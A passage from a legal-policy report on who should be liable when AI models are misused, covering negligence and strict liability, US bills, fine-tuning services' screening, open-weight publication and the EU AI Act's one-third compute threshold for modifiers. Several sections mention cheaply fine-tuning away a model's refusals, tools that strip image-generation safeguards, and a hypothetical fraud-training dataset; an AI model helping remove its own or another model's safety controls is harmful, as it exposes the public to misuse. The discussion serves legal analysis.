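Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself have been careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good legal answer, but it helps less when somebody misuses a general-purpose model. Such a model is almost never too harmful for anyone to use, because most of its users write cover letters and fix software. A jury could more easily find that the developer should have released it differently than that it should have withheld it. Weil's objection therefore keeps some force for the most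 general models.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed nearly the reverse of the rule this report examines. *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023) sets out the institute's position on the European Commission's draft liability law. Under its proposal, developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable. Providers of high-risk narrow systems would be liable only for fault, though they would have to prove that they took care or that their system did not cause the harm.

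Fernandez gives three reasons for the stricter rule. Victims cannot get or understand evidence about how a general-purpose system works. Judges cannot work out, case by case, how much care such a system needs. Developers use disclaimers and share too little information, which puts a disproportionate burden on the businesses that build on their systems.

The lack of evidence is a problem, but it doesn't require strict liability, since a court could instead make general-purpose developers prove that they took care. Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for models that clearly malfunction: the jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. This inference would help less with misuse, because a model that gives a criminal exactly what he asked for may be working as designed. As for complexity, courts already hear expert evidence about drugs and aircraft. Under strict liability, they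 wouldn't have to decide whether the developer took care, but they would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm.

The Commission abandoned its draft in early 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for European liability rules after incidents involving AI agents.

Kierans and colleagues also think generality raises the duty, but argue for wider duties of care rather than strict liability. A powerful general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer meant it for, whereas a system that ranks job applicants is dangerous because of how an employer uses it. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison works best for a developer whose poor security lets somebody steal its weights, since nuclear operators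 don't offer their fuel to the public.

#### Harms larger than the company

Neither rule works well when the harm could exceed the supplier's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. Without a safety programme, the chance of that damage is 2%. A $10 million programme would cut it to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%.

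Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the cheapest programme, because the $50 million programme costs $40 million more but reduces its expected loss by only $25 million (0.5% of its $5 billion). Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to owe nothing. That is true of the $50 million programme if a court would accept it as reasonable. The developer would then pay $50 million and avoid liability, whereas the cheapest programme would cost it $60 million, including the expected loss from a 1% risk of losing everything.

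On the same figures, neither rule would make the $200 million programme worthwhile for the developer, whose expected loss is only $100 million even with no programme. Yet moving from the $50 million programme to the $200 million one would cost another $150 million and spare the public $800 million of expected damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the government needs safety regulation for harms larger than a company can pay for.

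The proposal also faces a practical objection, because the modifiers it would expose to stricter liability are often much smaller than the original developers. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings cannot lose more than that, whether the harm is $1 million or $1 billion.

### Should only applications answer?

Andrew Ng would place liability only at the application level, and Jeremy Howard also opposes holding a model's creator liable. Their position has some appeal because a company that sells a medical chatbot knows that its users are patients and can test the answers they are likely to need. The developer of the underlying model may not know that the chatbot exists.

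But a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer doesn't need an application. If only application makers were liable, his victim could sue only him. There are also precautions that only the original developer can take. No application maker could do the filtering that kept knowledge of biological threats out of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and under Ng's rule the original developer would have no legal reason to do it.

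Howard is right that nobody can guarantee that a model will be used harmlessly, but negligence law doesn't require a guarantee. Car makers, for example, have to fit working brakes even though they can't prevent every crash.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous capabilities

A possible compromise is to impose strict liability only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities and leave other misuse to negligence. The ability to design a new pathogen without human help would count as abnormally dangerous, but the ability to send emails very efficiently would not, even though it also helps people who spread malware. This rule would treat general-purpose models and narrow fine-tunes alike, since either could have an abnormally dangerous capability.

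American courts impose strict liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is, and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most powerful models could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they note that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

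Misuse cases face a further obstacle because courts generally apply this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use of a product. A misuse claim against an AI developer would depend entirely on improper use.

The leading modern summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use from strict liability. More companies are likely to develop models with dangerous capabilities, and Ramakrishnan expects it to become harder to call such development unusual. Developers could then escape strict liability for a capability just as more criminals gained access to it.

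Legislators could remove these obstacles, but they would still have to say which capabilities count. ("What is being judged" covers why it is hard to separate a capability from the rest of a model.) Ramakrishnan compares three models, one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The risk falls from the first to the third, but there is no natural cutoff. A court hearing a negligence claim doesn't need one, because it can require more care as the risk increases.

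Strict liability could also discourage releases that prevent more harm than they cause. If attackers already have several models that are good at hacking, publishing another might help defenders more than it helps attackers. A developer that had to pay for attacks carried out with its model, but received nothing for attacks the model prevented, might keep it private.

### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering several proposals on AI liability, and two from 2026 are called the SAFE AI Act.

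Senator Mark Warner's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models that generate realistic images or video, and its liability provisions concern sexual images of children. It would ban tools made and promoted mainly for removing the technical controls that stop a model from producing such images. Victims could sue for either their actual losses or a fixed $50,000. A developer could also sue someone who supplied a tool that defeated its controls. Anyone who materially modifies a model and then distributes it would count as a developer.

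Warner's bill includes a purpose test for tools that strip safeguards. It also lets people sue if they were injured because a developer failed to add "sufficiently robust technical controls", which resembles a duty of care. But the drafting is unclear, because the part that creates this right to sue expressly forbids only supplying circumvention tools. A careless developer could argue that it has not broken any rule.

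The other SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's network on its own initiative better than it fits a model that obeys a criminal's order to do so.

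Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also focuses on AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim more broadly, as helping people harmed by AI systems claim damages from developers.

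Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. State judges make most negligence law, so victims could lose as much as they gain if the final wording also overrode their existing claims. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court under product liability principles.

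None of these proposals is law. As reported, their liability provisions do not give general-purpose models the lenient treatment that the proposal recommends.

### Could the supplier have built it differently?

Courts can apply a duty of care only if they can decide what a careful supplier would have done. Under one method, from product liability law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The victim has to show that the alternative was feasible when the manufacturer made the product. A car limited to 20 miles an hour would cause fewer deaths, but it would be a poor alternative because it would be much less useful.

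Menell and Nimmer would have used this test in the Betamax case, and they think Sony would still have won. Sony could have left out the remote control or the fast-forward button, but that would have annoyed people who recorded programmes to watch later and hardly hindered those who built up libraries of tapes. Blocking the recording of programmes whose owners objected was not practical at the time.

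The two tests differ when a cheap fix exists. Menell and Nimmer quote Randal Picker's example of a product with $10 million of lawful benefits and $100 of harmful uses. If a $5 change would prevent the harm and keep all the benefits, the seller should make it, but the staple-article rule would let the seller ignore it.

Anderson adapts the test to generative AI and calls the result "RAD-plus", where RAD stands for "reasonable alternative design". An AI company often runs a service as well as selling a product, so a court would examine its procedures along with its software. The court might ask whether the company had tried to break its own safeguards, filtered requests and outputs, and cut off repeat offenders. Refusing to let outside researchers test the model might also count against the company.

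Anderson and Menell and Nimmer wrote about copyright, where courts can no longer adopt their tests after Cox, but the tests are still useful for physical harm. Courts mostly don't treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, but a judge can consider the same alternatives when deciding whether a developer was negligent.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering is a good candidate for a reasonable alternative in biology, but Moonshot's results greatly weaken the case for filtering out hacking ability. For a company that runs its model on its own servers, checking customers might be the better alternative.

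The test works equally well for narrow models. The security firm could have vetted customers before giving them its adapter, instead of uploading the file for anyone to download. But an adapter made only to produce fake nudes of a private woman has no safer design, because its only function is harmful.

Anderson acknowledges that the test has drawbacks. AI changes so fast that a court may struggle to establish which safeguards were available on a given date, and companies keep much of the evidence secret. The higher standard might also slow development, although Anderson suspects this fear is exaggerated because the industry has enough money.

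### One standard, two suppliers

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison becomes

B < (reduction in P) × L.

Suppose a general-purpose model could help somebody cause $50 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs the original developer $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. This reduces expected harm by $50 million a year (0.001 × $50 billion), so the developer should add the safeguard. A modifier that sells a narrow fine-tune of the same model could check its training data for $50,000 a year. The check would cut the chance by 0.01 percentage points, which reduces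 expected harm by $5 million a year, so the modifier should do it. Both suppliers owe care under the same standard, but it requires the developer to spend 400 times as much.

Changing the figures can give the two suppliers different answers.

| Change to the example | Developer: harm avoided and cost | Modifier: harm avoided and cost | Who should take the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million for $20 million | $5 million for $50,000 | Both |
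| The possible harm is $10 billion | $10 million for $20 million | $1 million for $50,000 | Modifier only |
| The possible harm is $100 million | $100,000 for $20 million | $10,000 for $50,000 | Neither |
| The safeguard also blocks $40 million of lawful use | $50 million for $60 million | $5 million for $50,000 | Modifier only |
| The data check cuts the chance by only 0.00005 points | $50 million for $20 million | $25,000 for $50,000 | Developer only |

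With the other figures unchanged, only the modifier has to act if the possible harm is between $500 million and $20 billion. This is because the modifier's precaution is cheap, so the result supports the proposal less than it appears to. A developer that could achieve the same reduction for $50,000 would also have to act.

The last row resembles OpenAI's hacking experiment, in which fine-tuning added almost nothing to what gpt-oss could already do. Checking the data for such a fine-tune would prevent little harm, so a rule that was strict with the modifier and lenient with the developer would put the duty on the wrong party.

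Generality can both lower and raise the duty. A clumsy safeguard can block more lawful uses when a model has more of them, which is why the developer's answer changes in the fourth row. But a general-purpose model usually has more users too, and one safeguard can cover them all. If ten times as many people used the model and the same share were criminals, the safeguard might prevent about ten times as much harm at a similar cost. The developer would then have to add it even if the possible harm was only $10 billion.

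Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and juries seldom see the formula. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The best evidence of the risk will often come from the developer's own tests. Ramakrishnan warns that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to run those tests, since the results could prove that they knew of the danger.

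Errors in the estimates also matter more for expensive precautions. In the original example, the developer's safeguard is no longer worth its cost if its effectiveness was overestimated by a factor of more than 2.5. The modifier's data check is still worth its cost unless the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 100. A court could therefore be much more confident in finding that the modifier should have checked its data than that the developer should have spent $20 million.

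## Control after release: open weights, fine-tuning services and hosts

A van hire company that learns a customer is using its vans for burglaries can refuse his next booking, but a dealer that sold him an identical van cannot take it back. The staple-article rule treats both companies alike because the vans have the same lawful uses, even though only the hire company still has any control.

Suppliers of AI models likewise differ in whether they can stop harm. Premise 4 of the proposal is that liability should follow blame, and a supplier seems more to blame if it could have stopped the harm and did not. Its ability to do so depends little on whether the model is general or narrow, because a company can keep either kind on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download.

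### Three suppliers of the same model

A publisher of open weights, a fine-tuning service and a host might all supply the same general-purpose model, with the host supplying versions that other people have modified.

| Supplier | What it can know, and when | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Before release, the results of its own tests; afterwards, little beyond download counts, news reports and complaints | Further downloads from its own site |
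| Fine-tuning service | Before training, who the customer is and what the training data contains; after training, how the tuned model behaves; during use, each request and answer | The training, the release of the tuned model to the customer, all later use of it, and the customer's account |
| Host | At upload, the file, its description and the uploader's account; later, comments, download counts and complaints | Further downloads from its site, and the uploader's account |

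The publisher of open weights knows least about how people use the model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. The fine-tuning service knows most, but once a customer downloads the tuned weights, the service has no more control over that copy than a publisher would.

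A host could learn more about a file by running it, but it may have too many files to check. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a large host, had more than two million public models by 2025. Checking each one for ten minutes would take more than 330,000 hours. Uploaders' own descriptions are only a partial substitute for these checks. Hugging Face's standard model card has room for risks and limitations, but uploaders don't have to fill it in. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026 had no specific safety information.

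A complaint makes a host's job much easier, because the host then has one file to examine instead of two million. Under the 1998 American copyright statute that the justices discussed in Cox, a host can avoid liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner's notice and meets some other conditions, and it doesn't have to monitor its site. Anderson thinks this procedure suits chatbots badly, because only the user can see the chatbot's answer and the copyright owner has no web address to report. It suits a model host better, since each file has a public page. But the procedure covers only copyright. For most other claims, a host could try to rely on section 230, and courts would have to decide whether a model counts as something a user has posted.

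### Vicarious liability

Copyright law already bases one kind of liability on control. A supplier is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and gains a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The copyright owner doesn't have to prove that the supplier knew. The doctrine grew out of employers' liability for their employees. A 1976 congressional report, which Ochoa quotes, applies it to people who run for-profit venues where others perform music without permission.

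Cox did not change the law on vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's ruling on it. According to Ochoa, most courts find enough control if a supplier can cut off a user's access. Anderson says that a supplier with this power must use it to the fullest extent its system allows. He thinks a vicarious claim against OpenAI is possible, because OpenAI reserves the right to suspend anyone whose use could cause "risk or harm". Someone who has published a model's weights usually cannot cut off users' access.

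Financial benefit can be harder to prove. In Cox, the labels showed that file-sharing made up 13% of the company's traffic and that customers with 20 or more infringement notices paid higher monthly fees for extra data. The appeals court found this insufficient because people also pay for fast connections to stream films and play games. The labels had to show that the chance to infringe had attracted customers or led them to pay more.

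Anderson thinks that this chance attracts some chatbot subscribers, such as people who want pictures of characters from Studio Ghibli's films. It need not attract many, and offering a free version probably wouldn't help the company, since the free version advertises the paid one. A fine-tuning service that charges for each job benefits even more directly, because it earns a fee whenever a customer has it train a model that copies one illustrator's characters.

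Victims of other wrongs can rarely use this doctrine. Ochoa says that copyright law has extended it far beyond its origins, but that elsewhere it still mostly depends on a relationship like employment. A fraudster who rents a model is not the provider's employee, so his victims would have to argue that the provider was careless not to act, given its control, or that it knowingly helped him.

### Do suppliers gain by giving up control?

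Anderson, writing before Cox, argued that the law gave AI companies a bad incentive. The argument runs as follows.

1. Under the staple-article rule, a developer is not liable merely for designing and distributing a model with substantial lawful uses.
2. A developer that publishes its weights and has no further dealings with users has usually done nothing else that could make it liable, unless it encouraged infringement.
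3. A developer that monitors its users and can ban them has control over them, and it often earns money from their subscriptions.
4. The developer that monitors its users therefore faces claims that the publisher avoids.

Anderson warns that this could "reward a lack of oversight". A continuing relationship with users benefits everyone else, because the company can filter requests, ban repeat offenders and withdraw outdated versions of a model.

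*Cox* removed part of the legal difference between suppliers that keep control after release and those that don't. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, argues that the staple-article rule now also protects services that could monitor and control their customers. This is right for contributory liability, which an AI company no longer risks just because its monitoring has revealed an infringement.

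The difference remains for vicarious liability, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on that doctrine more. Ochoa thinks an honest reading of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) should make it just as hard to hold internet access providers vicariously liable. That reasoning may not help AI companies much. The majority observed that internet providers "cannot directly control how their Internet services are used", whereas a chatbot company can refuse a request before its model answers.

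Anderson's worry has a precedent in file-sharing. Napster kept a central index of its users' songs, so it could block songs and ban users. An appeals court held that it was probably liable for failing to do so, and Napster shut down. Grokster and StreamCast then operated without a central index. This protected them from vicarious liability in the lower courts, but not from the claim of inducement.

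AI companies have a stronger reason to keep control of their models, because they need it to charge for access. A company that published its best model to avoid uncertain copyright claims might lose most of its subscription income. The incentive to avoid such claims is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to keep records or review suspicious accounts, since a company can cut back on these and still charge its customers.

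Anderson describes a case in which Cybernet sold access to a group of websites, screened them in advance and gave them detailed advice about their content. A court held that this involvement gave Cybernet the right and ability to control infringement on the sites, which can disqualify a host from the protection of the 1998 statute. A host that reviewed every model and advised uploaders on improvements might fear the same result.

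Liability could also lead companies to withdraw monitored services, leaving their customers to use open-weight models. Gomes argues similarly that restricting access to open weights pushes people towards places where nobody is watching. The evidence for this includes smuggled chips and employees using chatbots that their companies have banned, so it supports the worry about liability only indirectly.

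#### Publication as a decision

A developer that publishes a model has still chosen to give up control of it, and a court hearing a negligence claim can ask whether that choice was careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 saboteurs would use a model to break into factories and each do $5,000 of damage to machinery a month. If the developer published the model, they would do $6 million of damage in a year. If it kept the model on its own servers and cut each saboteur off after two months, they would do $1 million. Publishing would therefore add $5 million of foreseeable damage.

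The developer may have good reasons to publish the weights anyway. Hospitals can run a published model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study it freely. But immediate publication would be harder to defend if the developer could have first offered the model as a service for six months and learned how people misused it.

This answers Anderson's worry about physical harm well, but saboteurs who lost access might switch to another open-weight model, in which case publication would have caused much less than $5 million of extra damage. The answer also doesn't help with contributory copyright claims, where carelessness is not enough for liability after Cox.

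### What licences can do

Some publishers try to keep a measure of control through licence terms, which set out how others may use the model. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) states that anyone who downloads or uses the company's published weights agrees to follow the policy, which also covers modified versions.

Chae and colleagues found such a policy for only 21.2% of the 500 popular models in their sample, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences leave almost no room for limits on use. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad permission to use and modify the work without first accepting any terms, and none of its conditions for passing on copies concerns the user's purpose. If a developer separately publishes a policy against fraud, that policy conflicts with the permission the developer has already given.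 Alibaba has this conflict with its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. They have permissive licences, and their model cards don't mention the company's separate usage policy.

A custom licence can forbid particular uses, but it may be difficult to enforce. An open-source licence is mainly a copyright licence, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright protects a model's weights, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it. American courts often decline to enforce terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them. A user who copied the file from a friend may not have agreed to any terms. Even if the terms are binding, the developer will rarely find out when someone breaks them.

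Licences probably work best on established companies, which have lawyers and sell products under their own names. They can also give a host a clear reason to remove a derivative, but they are unlikely to deter a fraudster who is already risking prison. A developer cannot use a licence to take away a victim's right to sue, because the victim never agreed to it.

### What fine-tuning services check

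A fine-tuning service can inspect what the customer uploads, so it doesn't have to rely on promises. OpenAI screens training data before it starts a job. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, quotes a message rejecting a file because too many of its examples broke OpenAI's policies. The customer says that the file was harmless and that OpenAI had accepted it for fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3.5.

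OpenAI also tests the finished model for 13 categories of harm, each with its own threshold, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning*. An organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access altogether, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from the GPT-4o period, describes similar checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before and after training. Microsoft stores only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. Thinking Machines Lab promises less, reserving in its *Service Terms of Use* "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do with its services.

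Neither OpenAI's list nor Microsoft's has a category for fraud. The closest is OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. A model that has learned to carry out fraud, rather than explain it, might pass a test for that category.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, so OpenAI will still control those models after customers can no longer create new ones. Microsoft was still expanding its own service in April, when it announced that customers could train one model, o4-mini, from more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026).

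### A dataset made for fraud

Suppose a customer uploads transcripts of 2,000 phone conversations to a fine-tuning service. In each, someone posing as a bank employee persuades an account holder to read out a security code, and a note records how much money the call brought in. The file has no evident use except fraud. The customer trains a model on it and uses the model to steal $300,000 from pensioners.

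One provider screens the file but misses the problem, because its filter checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the conversations are polite. It did not know about the fraud, so an aiding-and-abetting claim would almost certainly fail. The provider may still have been careless, since fraud is a well-known use of language models and adding it to an existing filter would probably be cheap. But because the pensioners lost only money, they might not recover anything even if they proved carelessness.

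Another provider has no screening and never opens the file. It also lacks knowledge, unless a court finds wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's test in patent cases, as Ochoa describes it, the defendant must believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to investigate is not enough. If a bank had warned the provider about this customer and the provider had then stopped keeping records for the account, a court applying the same test would probably treat the provider as if it had known.

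If liability depended only on knowledge, a provider that didn't screen files would be safer than one that did, because screening might bring a fraudulent file to an employee's attention. Under negligence law, by contrast, a provider that made no attempt to check is in a weaker position than one whose reasonable filter failed, because the file was already on its computers and checking it would have cost very little. For this incentive to work, courts must treat an honest but imperfect check as evidence of care. Providers must also be allowed to mistake a legitimate file for a fraudulent one, since a bank might upload similar conversations to train its staff to recognise scams. When a file looks suspicious, it would often be sensible to ask the customer what it is for.

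A third provider sees the file, understands it and trains the model anyway because the customer spends a lot. The pensioners have a strong aiding-and-abetting claim against this provider because it directly helped a particular customer whose plan it knew. Taamneh weighs help and knowledge on a sliding scale, and here both favour liability.

The provider could argue that it runs a general-purpose service and trained this model on its standard terms. In Mexico's case against the gun makers, the Supreme Court doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could be aiding and abetting. But a gun maker sells the same gun to everyone, while this provider used its own computers to turn one customer's records of fraud into a model for committing more.

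## When a modifier becomes responsible for the model

A fine-tuning service that trains a fraudster's model supplies both the base model and the changes to it. In the clinic example, one company published the model and a separate security firm made an adapter for it. Courts have long had to divide responsibility for products that one business makes and another assembles or alters.

### Sound parts and altered machines

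Patrick O'Neil served on an American warship in the 1960s and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. His family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, but other companies had made the asbestos materials that harmed him. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court rejected the claim. The court held that a manufacturer is liable for harm involving another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if the manufacturer played a substantial part in creating the harmful combination. Crane was not liable merely because it could foresee the navy using its valves with asbestos.

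A related rule protects the makers of component parts. The maker of a sound part is generally not liable for dangers in the finished product unless it had a substantial role in integrating the part into the product's design. Otherwise a company that made screws would need to be an expert on every machine containing them.

The rule helps explain Ramakrishnan's example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model into a diagnostic tool. The developer supplied a sound model and had no part in the medical training, so it would be hard to blame the developer for a wrong diagnosis. That might change if the developer's engineers had chosen the training data. A fine-tuning service that only ran a standard job might still be protected, because American courts don't usually treat technical help with a component as substantial participation in the design.

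The rule fits misuse less well, because the base model may supply much of the dangerous capability. Crane's valves did not contain the asbestos that made O'Neil ill, but gpt-oss already had most of the biological knowledge that OpenAI's researchers brought out by fine-tuning. The developer's argument is stronger when the modifier added the essential ingredient, such as a private woman's likeness, than when the modifier only brought out capabilities the model already had.

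New York's highest court decided a closer case about removing safeguards, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole and was injured. The court held that the machine's maker was not liable for its design, even if it could have foreseen that someone would deliberately bypass the gate, because manufacturers don't have to build safety features that are impossible to bypass. But in 1998 the same court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

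Some courts are less protective. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, quote a 1995 Ohio decision under which failing to design against "a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect". A developer that published weights knowing how cheaply people could remove the model's refusals would probably fare better under the New York rule.

If the security firm was careless, both its carelessness and the thief's crime came between the original developer's release of the model and the harm in the clinic's case. Neither wrong automatically excuses the developer. If releasing the model was careless because somebody might strip its safeguards and somebody else might use the result for crime, the developer should have guarded against those acts. In the university example, however, the developer had no particular reason to expect carelessness.

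### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on their "providers". The Act recognises that people can fine-tune these models into new ones, but doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). The "indicative criterion" is that the modification took more than a third as many computing operations as training the original model.

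Suppose training the base model took 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A fine-tune that takes 10²⁰ operations uses one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the original model. It would have to be about 33,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train it on about 167 million tokens, probably far more than the security firm's several thousand examples contain. Reaching the threshold would take about 5.6 trillion tokens. If the original training cost $50 million and every operation cost the same, the fine-tune would cost $500, and reaching the threshold would cost a modifier nearly $17 million.

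A small but dangerous change falls so far below the threshold because the threshold counts operations, which measure how much training somebody did, not what it taught. A modifier who wants to remove a model's refusals has to change only one behavior. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. But a firm that used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to teach the model to translate contracts would cross the threshold, even if the model became no more dangerous.

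If modifiers don't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is 330 times the computing used for the example fine-tune.

The Commission chose this measure because modifiers can often estimate it without testing the model, and because it is relative to the original training, so it does not discourage work on small models. A modification of that size also usually involves a lot of new data, which matters for the Act's documentation and copyright duties. For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has those duties only for its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified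 model. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should update a model's documentation, but a poor test of who has created a danger. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they cross the one-third threshold. On that reading, a dangerous change that takes little computing would not make the modifier a provider. The word "indicative" might allow a broader reading, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that computing is not the only factor that could count. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view from the Commission.

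It is also unclear who has to comply when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, and advises providers to require customers to report changes, submit to audits and cover any resulting fines. Those terms might work with a business customer, but a publisher of open weights often doesn't know who has modified its model. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that once a developer has given up control, the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model.

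These two views could leave nobody responsible for a dangerous derivative. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting hate bot, because the organisation would not be a provider and the original provider would not have done the fine-tuning.

The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so staying below the threshold doesn't protect a modifier from a victim's claim. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties when deciding what care a company should have taken. Some countries, including Germany, also let victims sue over breaches of laws meant to protect them. But a modifier who is not a provider doesn't have a provider's duties, so victims can't sue it for breaching them.

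### The Product Liability Directive

The EU deals with compensation in a separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm their defective products cause. The Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

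Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others can be liable as its manufacturer. Product-safety law determines which modifications are substantial. If that law has no criteria for the product, substantial modifications include changes to its intended functions or risk profile, according to the recitals. A fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations could easily change a model's risk profile. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect.

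Hacker and Holweg want courts to apply the AI Act's idea of substantial modification here too, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. That would be convenient for businesses, but combined with the one-third compute threshold, it would excuse almost every modifier. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by rejecting compute as the only test.

A seller can also become a manufacturer without changing the model's weights. DataGuidance quotes the Directive's definition, which includes anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product and so "presents themselves as its manufacturer". A business that sells somebody else's model under its own brand could therefore be liable for the model's defects.

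The Directive does much less about misuse. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. This includes some misuse, such as the recitals' examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Another recital, on proving a defect, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a clinic is not lawful, so a court may find that a model that helps a thief do it is not defective. The court might still find the clinic's scanner defective, because weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. An injured patient could therefore have a better claim against the scanner's manufacturer than against the model's suppliers.

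A court could still decide that the public is entitled to expect an AI model to resist obvious criminal requests. If it found a model defective for that reason, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability under the Directive.

Even then, many victims of AI misuse would get nothing under this law. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. Neither the clinic nor its patients could claim for the stolen records. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude could claim only if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm. These victims may still have claims under national law, such as negligence.

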